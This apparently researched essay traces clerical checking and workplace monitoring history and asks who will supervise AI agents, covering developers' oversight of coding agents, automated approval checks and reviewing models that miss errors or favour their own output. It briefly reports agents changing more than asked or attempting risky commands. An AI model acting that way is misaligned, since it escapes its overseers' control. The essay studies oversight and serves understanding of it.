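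In 1969 a group of auditors in Los Angeles founded an association for this work, now called ISACA, which has members all over the world. A scandal in 1973 helped the new profession. Staff at Equity Funding, an American financial company, had used its computers to help create tens of thousands of fake life-insurance policies, which the company sold to other insurers. A former employee, not the auditors, exposed the fraud, but the case made it difficult for auditors to leave the computer unexamined. The American accounting profession issued its first auditing standard on computerized accounts the following year, and after 2002 a federal law on company accounts created much more of this work.

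Computer auditing survived as an occupation, while verifier and control clerk jobs mostly disappeared. Programmers could describe exactly how to compare two sets of keystrokes or two totals, so programs eventually took over that work. Auditors had to decide what to test and whether to believe the answers. They also served investors and regulators, who wanted an opinion from someone who had not built the system, and a better payroll program did not remove that need.

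### Whom companies are hiring now

Companies are advertising for people who know about AI agents, but most of these jobs are for people who build them. In *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, Hatton and Lowney use job-advertisement data from their employer, Lightcast, to count more than 86,000 postings in 2025 that mentioned skills with agents. The median salary was $153,000, compared with $125,000 for IT jobs in general. Six of the ten most common occupations are technical, and new titles such as "AI orchestrator" are rare.

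The numbers are also small next to the whole labor market. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) finds that American postings asking for any AI skill passed one million in 2025, or 2.8 percent of all postings. If Lightcast's count covers the same postings, about 0.2 percent of them mentioned agents, and only some of those can have been for checking jobs.

Larger totals don't help much. The total in *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data* (Shapero, 2026) includes data annotators, who label examples for AI models and sometimes grade the models' answers. This is a kind of checking, but the total does not separate annotators from engineers, and annotators do much of their work for the companies that make models rather than for offices that use them.

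Some of the proposed jobs are senior. Srinivasan and Wei (2026), in *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers*, argue for a new kind of leader who is responsible for how a company's agents perform and work alongside people. PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* describes the duties, which include choosing performance measures, monitoring the agents' output for accuracy and auditing their decisions against company policy. An agent manager would do a lot of checking but also have authority over the agents, so the job is supervision. The proposal draws on examples from Salesforce, which sells agents and so has some interest in customers believing they can manage them.

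Job advertisements at this level are mostly for people who will design the checking. *Human-AI collaboration hiring accelerates as industries redesign work* (Gibson, 2026) lists postings that the research firm GlobalData collected. The insurer Chubb wanted a vice-president to decide which work employees keep and which goes to agents. State Street, a financial company, wanted a managing director to redesign its processes around AI. Somebody has to do the checking that these people design, but the list includes no postings for clerks and gives no totals.

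PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn’t Exist Before AI* (2026) includes "model evaluators" among the 13 new kinds of job that the software company Box has created because of AI. They seem closer to the computer auditor than to the image balancer, because their job is to help the company choose between models, not to check each day's work for mistakes.

The work that most resembles clerical checking is at the low end of the pay scale. The Jamaica Gleaner's *AI is creating jobs as well as erasing them* (2026) describes growing employment in "cleaning up" after language models, which most agents run on, and in quality control of the models' output. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) summarizes a Guardian report that listings for clean-up work rose by 87 percent, though the rise may be from a very low starting point. Freelancers also complained that clients offered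 too little for the work, perhaps because clients believed the software had already done most of it.

Pay may also be a problem for managers. Their salaries have long depended partly on how many people they manage, and Clark (2026), in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, asks what should happen when the staff are agents. Under the old rule, someone who checks payments made by 50 agents but has no human staff would earn very little for that work, even if one missed error could cost more than a year's salary.

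There is some evidence of hiring at the top and at the bottom, but very little yet of jobs in between like the image balancer's. Job advertisements are a poor way to look for those middle jobs, though. Cabot filled its balancing jobs mainly by retraining people who already worked downstairs, so anyone counting newspaper advertisements in 1995 would probably have missed them. A firm that moves six accounts-payable clerks to checking an agent's invoices would be just as hard to see in Lightcast's data. Firms may also add the checking to existing jobs without creating new ones. Hatton and Lowney think this is about as likely as new job titles, and point out that email was once a special skill but never produced an occupation called "Email Writer".

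### Whether the jobs would last

Even if firms do create these jobs, better software may soon remove them. As Cabot's software became able to read more of the checks, the bank began to need fewer keyers for each million. An official told the economists that "there is always a demand for good keyers," but they replied in the paper that "always" was too strong. High pay didn't mean the job was secure, since the best keyers were then the highest-paid workers in the department, at $13.50 an hour.

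Americans then wrote fewer and fewer checks, although the paper quotes a Federal Reserve projection that the number would grow by 1 percent a year for 15 years. A law passed in 2003 also made it much easier for banks to exchange images of checks instead of the checks themselves. A checking job can disappear because the software stops making mistakes or because nobody needs the thing being checked.

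People who correct an agent may also be helping to make themselves unnecessary. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups are paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. An invoice checker who corrects an agent all day is doing similar teaching if the company keeps the corrections and uses them for training.

One reply is that when work becomes cheaper to produce, companies produce more of it, so there is more to check. If an agent makes half as many errors per item but produces four times as many items, there are twice as many errors. This seems to be happening in programming. *How 1 tech company created 13 new types of jobs* (2026), a New York Times article about Box reprinted in The Star, reports that companies want more security experts to examine the code that AI writes. The argument is much less convincing for accounts payable,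 because the number of invoices a company receives depends mostly on what it buys, and a faster agent does not make suppliers send more.

Aaron Levie, Box's chief executive, expects the company's new AI jobs to be long-term because the models keep changing and customers need help with each new one. He thinks hiring might level off when AI progress slows. Levie sells AI products and would probably like customers to expect to need help for a long time, but his point is fair. An agent that was reliable last month may behave differently after its supplier replaces the model inside it, and somebody has to find that out. Stephan Meier, a professor at Columbia Business School quoted in the same article, says it is unclear whether such jobs are permanent. He also points out that office computers led to whole IT departments, which did last.

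The keyers' history is a better guide to some checking jobs than to others. Keyers supplied what the software could not read, so they lost work each time its reading improved. Image balancers also dealt with missing checks and with stores that had added up their checks wrongly, problems that better reading would not have prevented. Some of an invoice checker's work would last just as long, because suppliers will keep billing twice for the same delivery. But unlike Cabot's software, a better agent could learn to notice such errors too.

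A company that employs a checker only because its agent misreads one invoice in fifty will have little reason to keep the job once the agent misreads only one in five thousand. But its outside auditors will still want to know who, apart from the agent, looked at the payments, because even a more accurate agent cannot independently check its own work.

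## The view that everyone who uses agents becomes a supervisor

On this view, whoever gives an agent a task also oversees it, so firms may never need a separate job for watching agents. Supervision becomes part of almost every office job, much as typing did. An invoice clerk, a marketing assistant and a finance director would each direct a few agents without needing a new title.

### The "agent boss"

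The best-known version of this view is Microsoft's "agent boss". *The 2025 Annual Work Trend Index* (2025), which announces the company's yearly survey, calls this "a new role for everyone". The full report, *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), defines an agent boss as "someone who builds, delegates to, and manages agents to amplify their impact" and predicts that every worker "will need to think like the CEO of an agent-powered startup". One example is a start-up that did without a chief marketing officer and gave a junior marketer AI to run its campaigns.

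Microsoft sells agents and the tools to build them, so it gains if customers expect to give agents to every employee. Its survey gives the prediction only modest support. In February and March 2025, a research firm asked 31,000 people with desk jobs in 31 countries which activities they could see becoming part of "your job scope or your team's scope" within five years. Among leaders, meaning people in middle or senior posts with some influence over matters such as hiring and budgets, 36 percent picked managing agents. Among other employees, 21 percent did. Microsoft presents these as people who expect to manage agents, but someone who thought a colleague would do it could also have picked it, and even so nearly four in five ordinary employees didn't.

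For Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), the same firm surveyed 20,000 people in ten countries. All of them already used AI at work, so the results can't show how many office workers direct agents. Only 16 percent counted as advanced users, a group that Microsoft defined partly by their use of agents for complex work. By 2026 Microsoft was also describing a narrower job, in which employees decide what they want and review what they get, while leaders redesign the work and the IT department controls what the agents may do. The report lists "Who has the authority to update the workflows that agents run?" among the questions that each company must still answer, though the head of a start-up would not normally have to ask it.

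People in software teams describe a similar change with less enthusiasm. Cate (2026), in *What do managers even do now?*, writes about a colleague who suddenly realized that running several agents and being responsible for the results had made them a manager. Cate, who coaches engineering leaders, thinks such people need to learn how managers build reliable processes, but their employers are mostly telling them to go faster.

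A better argument for this view than the survey figures is that the person who asked for a piece of work usually knows what it was for. A specialist checker can see that a report adds up, but may not know that the finance director wanted last year's figures left out. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or changed more than the developer wanted (51 percent). About a third had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. An outsider would struggle to recognize most of these problems without asking the developer what the agent was supposed to do.

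### When managers began to do their own typing

Office work has spread from specialists to everyone before. Until the 1980s a manager usually dictated a memo, and a secretary took it down in shorthand, typed it, copied it and filed it. In *The case of the disappearing secretary*, Manthorpe describes how his mother, a secretary, came back from maternity leave in the early 1980s to find that the bosses had "seemingly overnight" started doing their own typing. Her company leased computers to businesses, so it probably changed sooner than most.

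Elsewhere the change took decades. The United States had about 250,000 typists and word-processing operators around 2000, and now has around 45,000. It had about 1.8 million secretaries and administrative assistants in 2023, or 1.1 percent of the workforce. Manthorpe compares this with roughly 18 percent in 1984, but the 1984 figure covers all clerical workers, so the comparison can't measure the decline of secretaries. He also points out that many administrators now work under newer titles, in human resources or compliance, for example. All these figures count jobs. They are consistent with managers doing their own letters, email and travel bookings, but they don't show how many hours managers spent on that work.

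The economist Peter Sassone compared typical office departments with departments whose staff kept more closely to work that matched their skills. Newport's *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization* quotes his conclusion that a typical office could save more than 15 percent of its payroll, or about $7,400 per employee per year, by employing more administrative staff and fewer managers and professionals. If the professionals had been fitting the clerical work into spare moments, hiring people to do it would have saved very little. So they were probably doing it in time they were paid to spend on other work, and nobody had reduced their other duties to match. But Sassone's figure is a calculation of what companies could save, not a measurement from companies that restructured, and it doesn't isolate the effect of computers.

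Some of the secretaries' work stopped being done at all. Secretaries had once written full minutes of meetings, but Manthorpe cites a 1996 report by the British Institute for Employment Studies which noted that the record of some meetings was now a few bullet points, often taken down by managers. The same could happen to oversight. If a company closes its checking department and tells everyone to check their own agents, employees will probably do the checks they need for their own work and drop some of the rest.

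Manthorpe expects that "AI will turn everyone into an accidental manager", just as computers made everyone an accidental secretary. The comparison works well for time but less well for authority. A manager who typed a letter took over a subordinate's task and kept full power over what the letter said. An employee who directs an agent takes over part of a manager's task without automatically gaining the manager's powers.

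### What developers do when they oversee agents

Software developers were the first large group to work this way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week or more. Twelve were from Microsoft, where the researchers work, because developers at other companies were reluctant to discuss confidential projects. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight.

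The first was setting limits beforehand. One engineering manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another developer maintained a file of standing instructions and called it the project's most important asset. Others left the default settings alone.

Developers also planned the work with the agent. They discussed and revised a draft plan with it, asked why it proposed a particular approach, and split large tasks into small ones they could test separately. One developer had learned to do this after giving an agent too much freedom. The agent made a technical decision in one part of the project, lost track of it hours later and made a different one elsewhere.

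They rarely watched the agent run, because most tasks were small and some took less than a minute. Correcting an agent mid-task was also difficult. One developer found it easier to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing the result afterwards. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on him knowing exactly how the code worked. Others took shortcuts, such as skimming the agent's summary, trusting the code if it passed its tests, or assuming that the agent had followed the agreed plan. One released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

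Between them, these developers assigned work, checked it, corrected it and answered for it, which is much more than clicking "approve". The only part of supervision they mostly skipped was watching. A year later, 57 percent of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. Agents may have been doing longer tasks by then, or people may describe themselves as more watchful in a questionnaire than in an hour's conversation. The 17 developers are close to a best case, since they had long experience, generous employers and tasks they had themselves cut down to a manageable size.

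### How often users approve and interrupt

Records of actual use are less easily biased than interviews. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports usage figures for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with about 5 percent for beginners.

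Anthropic takes this to mean that people change their method as they learn. Beginners approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but people who go on to complete 750 sessions may have been bolder from the start. Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent were to supply missing technical information or corrections, while 17 percent came from users who found the agent slow or excessive.

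Most correction seems to happen after the agent has stopped. In the real coding sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted the agent only 3.5 to 5.2 percent of the time but objected after about 46 percent of prompts. They objected about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when they shared the coding, but the code written entirely by the agent introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per thousand lines. This suggests that users can object often and still miss serious problems, although the projects may have differed in other ways.

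Users also check some things more closely than others. They approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to portray the approvals as reflexive. Most of the requests were probably for harmless commands, which users were right to approve. But Wu and colleagues, who had no product to defend, found something similar. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

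Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows the division clearly in a larger set of about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, so they supervised the goal fairly closely and the method much less. Someone supervising an invoice agent this way would notice if it paid the wrong supplier's bill, but perhaps not if it opened the payroll files in the process.

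### Directing an agent without authority over it

Many employees will not choose their agent, but that alone doesn't prevent them from supervising it. Supervisors of clerks often inherited their staff and had little say over pay, yet they could stop a clerk who was making mistakes and change how the clerk did the job.

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues supervised each task but not the agent itself. He could stop the agent and reject its code, but another team had connected it and had probably also chosen its model, and he "just sort of" got the effects. Employers can also decide how often an agent has to ask for approval. Anthropic lets administrators set the starting mode for a whole organization, and one customer, Garner Health, made the automated check the default for all 550 of its employees.

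Suppose an accounts-payable clerk can send back any payment, but only the IT department can change the agent's instructions. The agent treats a credit note as a bill, and the clerk sends the payment back. The next week the agent makes the same mistake with another credit note, and the clerk sends that payment back too. This is checking, much like the work of the old control clerks. Calling the clerk an agent boss would add responsibility but no power, and the clerk could be blamed for mistakes that only IT can fix. The title would be more accurate if the clerk could pause the agent until IT corrected the instructions.

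An employer who judges people only on output leaves this authority in place but discourages the clerk from taking the time to use it. Agents did seem to save time for the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 83 percent of whom said that agents had reduced their workload. But 63 percent found at least half of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. Employees could use the hours an agent saves to supervise it properly, but not if their employer has already filled those hours with more work, much as happened with the typing.

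### From developers to clerks

Almost all of this evidence comes from software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic counted among its business customers. No other field accounted for more than a few percent. Whether the evidence applies to clerical work depends partly on what a person needs to know to direct an agent well.

The evidence on that point is encouraging. Anthropic used a model to rate how well the user in each of the 400,000 sessions understood the task, which is different from knowing how to program. An accountant who had never written code but could state exactly which rules a reconciliation must follow would count as an expert. Novices' sessions met the strictest test of success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that produced code, the success rate of each of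 the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of that of software professionals. A clerk who has processed invoices for ten years may therefore be better at directing an invoice agent than the programmer who installed it. But the success ratings also came from a model that read the transcripts, and most of these users had chosen to use a coding tool, so they may be keener than clerks whose employers give them an agent.

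The work differs too. Developers can usually test code before they release it, and can restore an earlier version if something breaks. A developer who approves a harmless-looking command without checking it can still read the finished code. A payment is itself the finished work, so a clerk who approves one without checking it may have to ask a stranger for the money back. Developers' habit of checking results carefully but approving actions carelessly would be much more dangerous in accounts payable.

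Clerks also may not have given the agent its task. An invoice agent can start work when an invoice arrives, without anyone asking it to. This weakens the best argument for having users supervise, which is that they know what they asked for. If the invoice is for forty chairs, the person who knows whether the firm ordered them is probably a manager in another department who has never seen the agent and doesn't know it is about to pay for them.

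## The view that software takes over the supervising

In the case of the forty chairs, another program could look up the original purchase request, find that the office manager had asked for thirty, and hold the payment before anyone in accounts saw the invoice. People who expect software to do most of the supervising imagine something like this. Agents would do the work, other software would watch, check and stop them, and employees would handle only the cases that the software referred to them.

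A reviewing program can check every payment instead of a sample, without the lapses that boredom causes in people. It can also keep up when several hundred agents together take thousands of steps a minute, which is too fast for any person to follow. Offices have given part of a supervisor's job to machines before, through electronic monitoring, which automatically records how fast, how much or how accurately someone works.

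### How a terminal became a supervisor

In a paper office, a supervisor could see the work piling up on each desk. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987) points out that once the work moved onto computers, supervisors learned very little about it by watching clerks at their terminals. Employers got the missing information from the computers' own records.

Many customer-service departments had an automatic call distributor, a machine that sent each incoming call to a free clerk. To do this it had to keep track of every clerk, so it recorded when each call arrived, who took it, how many seconds they took to answer, how long the call lasted and how often they put the caller on hold. This produced more entries than anyone could make sense of, so monitoring software sorted and averaged them, and picked out the calls or clerks that were far from the average. The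 supervisor had a screen showing who was talking, waiting or on a break, and could also get a daily or weekly summary.

These counts meant little without a standard for comparison. Some employers used standard times, which an industrial engineer worked out by splitting a job into small movements. The standard was 2.9 seconds for stapling some papers and 14.2 seconds for opening an envelope and taking out the contents. In a sample weekly report from a Maryland health insurer, one clerk had processed 482 claims of a type that should take 2 minutes 47 seconds each, so the software credited the clerk with 22.4 hours of work. The software added credit for the clerk's other tasks to reach a total of 32 hours, which the supervisor could compare with the hours the clerk had been available.

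The software monitored work more closely than any human supervisor could, but it did little else. An engineer had decided how long a claim should take, and a manager decided whether to praise, retrain or dismiss a clerk. Judging quality usually required a person too. At American Express, supervisors and a quality-assurance worker from outside the unit regularly listened to calls. At the insurer Equitable, a union contract based 80 percent of a claims examiner's evaluation on computer statistics and 20 percent on the supervisor's judgment.

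### The 1987 inquiry

Two committees of the House of Representatives had asked the agency for the study, and its *Introduction* lists the sources. Alan Westin, a privacy scholar, gathered information from 110 public and private organizations. The agency's staff held interviews covering 35 workplaces, another researcher interviewed 41 monitored workers, and labor unions supplied 34 cases. These workplaces were not a random sample, and unions were more likely to hear about the bad ones.

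The agency estimated that computer statistics fed into the evaluation of 4 to 6 million American office workers. This became the study's best-known number, but it is weak, and the agency itself said that no reliable figures existed. It started from Westin's judgment that employers used such statistics to evaluate 20 to 35 percent of clerks who worked at terminals. But 4 to 6 million is roughly that share of all clerical workers, who numbered about 20 million in 1980, and many of them did not work at terminals. The estimate may therefore be too high. In a separate survey of 45 large firms in New York, only eight used such data to evaluate individuals. Senator Paul Simon nevertheless called 6 million a conservative estimate in a 1991 hearing, published as the U.S. Senate's *Privacy for Consumers and Workers Act* (1992).

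The findings on fairness are more useful because they explain why the same equipment caused a revolt in one office and hardly any complaint in another. Employees mostly objected to rising quotas, to standards that ignored slow computers and difficult customers, and to managers who used the figures to punish people. They were more likely to accept monitoring when they had helped to set the standards and could see and challenge their own records. In Westin's sample, only about a third of the organizations that used monitoring to evaluate individuals had such policies.

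The agency concluded that monitoring probably contributed to stress, but that nobody had yet separated its effect from that of the rest of the job. In a survey of women who read four American magazines, 49 percent of those whose work a machine monitored or controlled called their jobs very stressful, compared with 33 percent of all respondents. But the readers had chosen to reply, and monitored jobs also tended to be fast, repetitive and closely controlled. Directory-assistance operators, for example, had a computer that both timed their calls and sent them the next one, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused their stress. One study of telecommunications workers found no direct link between monitoring and stress-related illness, but it did find that monitored workers had less control over their jobs, which other research had linked to such illness.

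Employers in Norway, Sweden and West Germany kept the records but avoided much of the quarrel by generally measuring groups instead of individuals. A system at Norway's social security administration collected daily statistics on each employee but reported only totals for each work group. Swedish unions sometimes agreed to individual monitoring, for example to prevent theft. West German employers had to consult an elected works council before they introduced equipment to monitor staff, and many contracts restricted or banned individual measurement.

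Unions and labor law had much more power in these countries than in the United States, so American firms could not simply copy the arrangement. But at least one North American company, Bell Canada, tried something similar. It stopped timing individual operators, except new ones, and used office-wide averages instead. Efficiency did not decline, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Simon read out at the hearing. One company's experience is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the individual monitoring was unnecessary.

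### When the computer counts quantity

Work is easier to count than to judge, and workers who know what the computer counts may neglect what it doesn't. Irving, Higgins and Safayeni (1986), in *Computerized performance monitoring systems*, looked for this neglect among clerical workers. They compared 50 people at two organizations with computer monitoring to 94 people in similar jobs at three organizations without it.

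Among monitored workers, 31 of 50 said their evaluations put too much emphasis on quantity, compared with 19 of the 80 unmonitored workers who answered the question. Monitored workers also thought managers cared too little about quality, and they reported more stress and worse relations with colleagues. But they thought monitoring gave a more accurate and complete picture of their work. About half of each group was satisfied with how their employer evaluated them.

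Nearly half of the monitored workers (23 of 49) thought they were supervised too closely, compared with 17 of 91 in the other group. If software had replaced human supervisors, the two groups might have felt about equally supervised. It seems more likely that these employers had added software monitoring to the existing human supervision.

The study was small and recorded opinions, so it cannot show that the work itself got worse. A mail-order firm that Westin visited is a more concrete case. After the firm began to monitor its order clerks, staff turnover rose to 80 percent, and clerks hurrying to meet their targets filled orders wrongly. The firm scrapped the system after several years. Its replacement still counted each clerk's output, but the new standards allowed for busy periods and slow computers and put accuracy ahead of speed. Several dozen long-serving employees told the researchers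 that the new system was fair.

A larger study also suggests that the damage is avoidable. In *The Impact of Computerized Performance Monitoring on Service Work*, Grant and Higgins (1991) used responses from 1,498 workers in 51 Canadian service organizations. They concluded that monitoring may not raise output, and that even where it does, it need not make service less important. The effect depended on the monitoring system's features, which employers can change, and on whether the computer was credible. This study should carry more weight than the smaller one, though it also relied on workers' own reports.

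For an invoice office, the lesson is mainly about how to measure its agents' performance. A company that rates its agents by the number of invoices they clear will probably find them clearing doubtful ones, because the people who configure them will loosen the rules until the numbers look good. This can happen without anyone intending it, through a series of small adjustments that each look sensible.

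### The same records in different hands

Shoshana Zuboff, a social scientist at Harvard, spent years studying workplaces that were installing computers, from paper mills to insurance offices. She noticed that when a computer automates a task, it also records how the work went, and she called this recording "informating". Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* gives a careful account of the argument she built on this.

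Workers in a paper mill once judged the pulp by its feel and smell. With the new controls, they had to learn to read the process from figures on a screen. Workers who became good at this could understand the mill better than their managers did. That was an opportunity for the company, but it made some managers feel they were losing their authority. Zuboff thought such managers would try to keep the information to themselves and use it to check up on people. Workers would respond by using the system to protect themselves, for example by making sure the record looked right. The managers, who now relied on that record, would gradually lose touch with what was really happening.

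Zuboff (1988), in her book chapter *The Information Panopticon*, named this kind of workplace after a prison design in which a guard could watch any inmate without the inmate knowing when. She did not think it was inevitable, because the outcome depended on managers' choices. But the Los Angeles Times' review of the book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), reports that she thought scrutiny of workers was the likely result in the short term.

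Both of her outcomes appear in the 1987 inquiry. An airline used recordings of its reservation clerks' calls to give them profiles of how they spoke to customers. One clerk, who had been certain of using customers' names, was surprised to see how rarely it happened. After clerks saw the profiles, their use of names rose by 87.5 percent. But bank loan officers who disliked their monitoring system fed it false information. Zuboff's book has been cited more than it has been tested. Burton-Jones examined 186 articles that cite it in leading information-systems journals and classified 153 as citing it only in passing.

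In 1987 the sociologist Paul Attewell challenged the popular picture of the computerized sweatshop, partly by pointing out that office sweatshops were older than computers. *Electronic monitoring in the workplace*, which draws on his history, describes typewriters that had mechanical keystroke counters before 1913, and telephone companies that measured operators' speed and listened to their calls from the 1920s. Since employers were counting keystrokes before they had computers, computers cannot be the only reason some offices were harsh. *Electronic monitoring in the workplace* replies that the scale was new, as was monitoring that workers hardly noticed. This is a fair reply, because a supervisor with a stopwatch had to be present and could time only a few people at once.

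Attewell's point makes it harder to predict how software will affect supervision. A company that has always trusted its clerks may use an agent's records to help them learn, while one that has always timed them may do so more precisely.

### AI models that review other agents

An agent's log is like the call distributor's, but longer. It can record each instruction the agent received, each file it opened, each tool it used and what the tool returned. A dashboard summarizes the log in the kind of figures an office manager would have recognized in 1987, such as the number of tasks finished, the cost of each and how often the agent failed or asked for help.

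A reviewing model is an AI model that reads what an agent proposes to do or has produced, compares it with written instructions, and then lets it through, blocks it or refers it to a person. Office software in the 1980s could time a clerk's phone call but could not check whether the clerk had given the customer the right answer, so someone had to listen in. A reviewing model can read a letter to a supplier and flag a promised refund that the contract doesn't allow. This ability is the best reason to think that software could take over much more of supervision than it did in the 1980s.

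Engineers may use the log to find out why an agent failed, a finance manager may glance at the dashboard every morning, and an auditor may ask about one payment eight months later. No human will ever read most of the entries, which is fine only if the reviewing model is reliable.

Software development has moved furthest in this direction. In Anthropic's coding agent, an automated check now replaces most requests for permission. Users had approved nearly all of those requests, so the check may not have had to be very strict to match them. But judging the quality of work is a broader task than deciding whether a command is dangerous, and the evidence that software can do it is less encouraging. The research group Epoch AI found in November 2026 that leading models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

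A company that uses one model to pay invoices and review the payments should expect the review to repeat some of the payment mistakes. Keypunch verifiers had the same problem, since a mistake on the original form passed as a match. Using a different model for the review may help somewhat. A separate record, such as the warehouse's note of what arrived, should help more, because it gives the reviewer a fact that the paying agent did not supply.

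Even a good reviewing model leaves work for people. In an invented example, agents handle 5,000 invoices a day and get 100 of them wrong. The model catches 90 of the errors and also holds 2 percent of the correct invoices by mistake. People then have to check 188 invoices, 98 of them correct, and ten wrong payments still go out. The company will find out about those ten only if someone complains or a person checks a sample of the payments that the model passed. A buyer would want to know how many errors the model actually missed, but the dashboard can't show that.

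### Who ends up being watched

Records that a company collects about its software can easily become records about its staff. In the 1980s the data-processing department of a bank in the American Midwest installed a device that logged every database inquiry, to make sure the computers responded quickly enough. Each entry included the user and the time, and when managers saw the reports, they realized they could also measure how long individual employees took to finish a transaction. At least some departments then used the reports to monitor people, which nobody had planned.

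Managers could also use an agent's log to monitor the people who supervise it. The log may show who started each task, how long that person took to approve the result and how often they overruled the agent. Suppose one accounts-payable clerk takes four minutes to approve a payment and the others take twenty seconds. The slow clerk may be the only one who opens the invoice. But a dashboard of average approval times would make that clerk look like the problem, and a manager who acted on it would train the whole department to click faster. Software the company bought to supervise its agents would then weaken the clerks' own supervision of them.

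Logs can also lead employers to blame the wrong person. Cindia Cameron of 9to5, a working women's organization, told the U.S. Senate about an insurance employee whose employer routinely gave her computer ID to temporary staff. The temporary staff worked more slowly, so the statistics under her ID got worse. The company refused to let her see them and later fired her. Cameron was campaigning for a law to limit monitoring, and the employer did not give its side at that point, but it is easy to see how such a mix-up could happen. An agent that works under an employee's login creates the same confusion, and the employee may have trouble proving which of them did what.

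The Norwegian practice suggests a partial remedy. A company could keep detailed records of each agent but report figures about its employees only by team. It could still trace an agent's mistakes, and a careful clerk would have less reason to hurry. But if a payment goes wrong, the company will still want to know who approved it, so it could not keep employees completely anonymous.

### What would count as replacing supervisors

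In 1982 AT&T and the Communications Workers of America, a union, reorganized a hotel-billing office in Tempe, Arizona, so that its operators, about 100 in all, had no first-line supervisors and only one higher-level manager, who acted as an adviser. The computer still measured the average time per call, but only for the whole office. The office did at least as well on that measure as conventional ones, had fewer customer complaints and less absence, and saved a good deal on managers' salaries. It closed soon after the breakup of AT&T, for unrelated reasons.

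The operators had replaced the supervisors, though someone who looked only at the organization chart might have concluded that the computer had. The operators took turns at the administrative duties, and small groups of them sat beside colleagues, listened to a few calls and discussed what they heard.

The same question applies to a company that says its agents now supervise each other. The company would have to count all the hours that people spend on supervision before and after the change, because a drop in the number of people with "supervisor" in their titles would prove very little. Those hours include writing the reviewing model's instructions, investigating its alerts, checking samples of what it passed and answering angry suppliers. If the total falls for the same amount of work, and an independent check finds no more errors than before, the software has replaced some human supervision.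 If the clerks' hours fall and the analysts' hours rise by as much, the supervision has moved from the clerks to the analysts.

Counting hours would still not show who has the authority to change the standards. In the 1980s, standard times needed regular updates because a new kind of insurance policy or a change in the rules could make them wrong. The monitoring software went on comparing clerks with the old standard until a specialist changed it. A reviewing model may do better, since it could detect that many good invoices are failing the same test and suggest a new test. A company could check this by changing something the instructions don't cover, such as the way a large supplier issues credit notes, and seeing whether the software adapts correctly before a person steps in.

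It would also have to establish who is allowed to approve the new test. If the reviewing model can suggest a change but an analyst in the finance department has to accept it, the analyst is supervising the agents, and perhaps also many clerks who have never heard of the analyst.

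## Does the technology decide, or the people who control it?

The four views of who will supervise AI agents are based mostly on what the software can do. But the bank that photographed its checks used the same cameras to create a checking job in one department and abolish one in another. If its managers had that much choice, we could not predict who will supervise an agent even from a perfect description of it.

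Research on middle managers has the same problem on a larger scale. Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed sixteen studies. Seven, including those by Hoos and Whisler, linked computers to fewer middle managers or to changes that might reduce their number. The other nine linked computers to more middle managers or to bigger jobs for them.

### The studies that found more managers

H. C. Lee (1964) compared the staff of three departments at a shoe manufacturer before and after it computerized its merchandising and production planning. The number of clerks fell by 17 percent and the number of managers rose by more than 22 percent. At those rates, an office with ten clerks per manager would end up with about seven. One of the three departments was data processing, so some of the new managers may have been running the computers.

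Marshall Meyer (1968) studied 254 city, county and state governments. Automation was associated with more levels of management, especially in the middle, but also with more people under each first-line supervisor, so clerks had less direct oversight. Peter Blau and colleagues (1976) found more levels and more managers in 110 New Jersey manufacturing companies, with fewer people under each manager. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Huseyin Leblebici (1977) found more levels and more departments in 38 small manufacturers, where decisions tended to move to lower levels.

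Researchers on this side think that middle managers do much more than carry messages. Somebody has to interpret the figures a computer produces, and a manager who no longer compiles reports can use the time for decisions that used to wait. In a 1964 study of eight companies, middle managers did more planning and staffing after computerization and spent less time controlling the work.

The most detailed explanation comes from Klatzky's study of 53 state employment agencies, *Automation, Size, and the Locus of Decision Making* (1970). Klatzky expected automation to centralize decisions, because top managers would get information faster, but found the opposite. The agencies automated only their most routine work, which relieved first-line supervisors of many daily problems and gave them time for decisions their own managers had been making. Those managers could in turn take over decisions from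 the level above, and so on up to the director, who gained time for long-range planning. Klatzky called this the "cascade effect".

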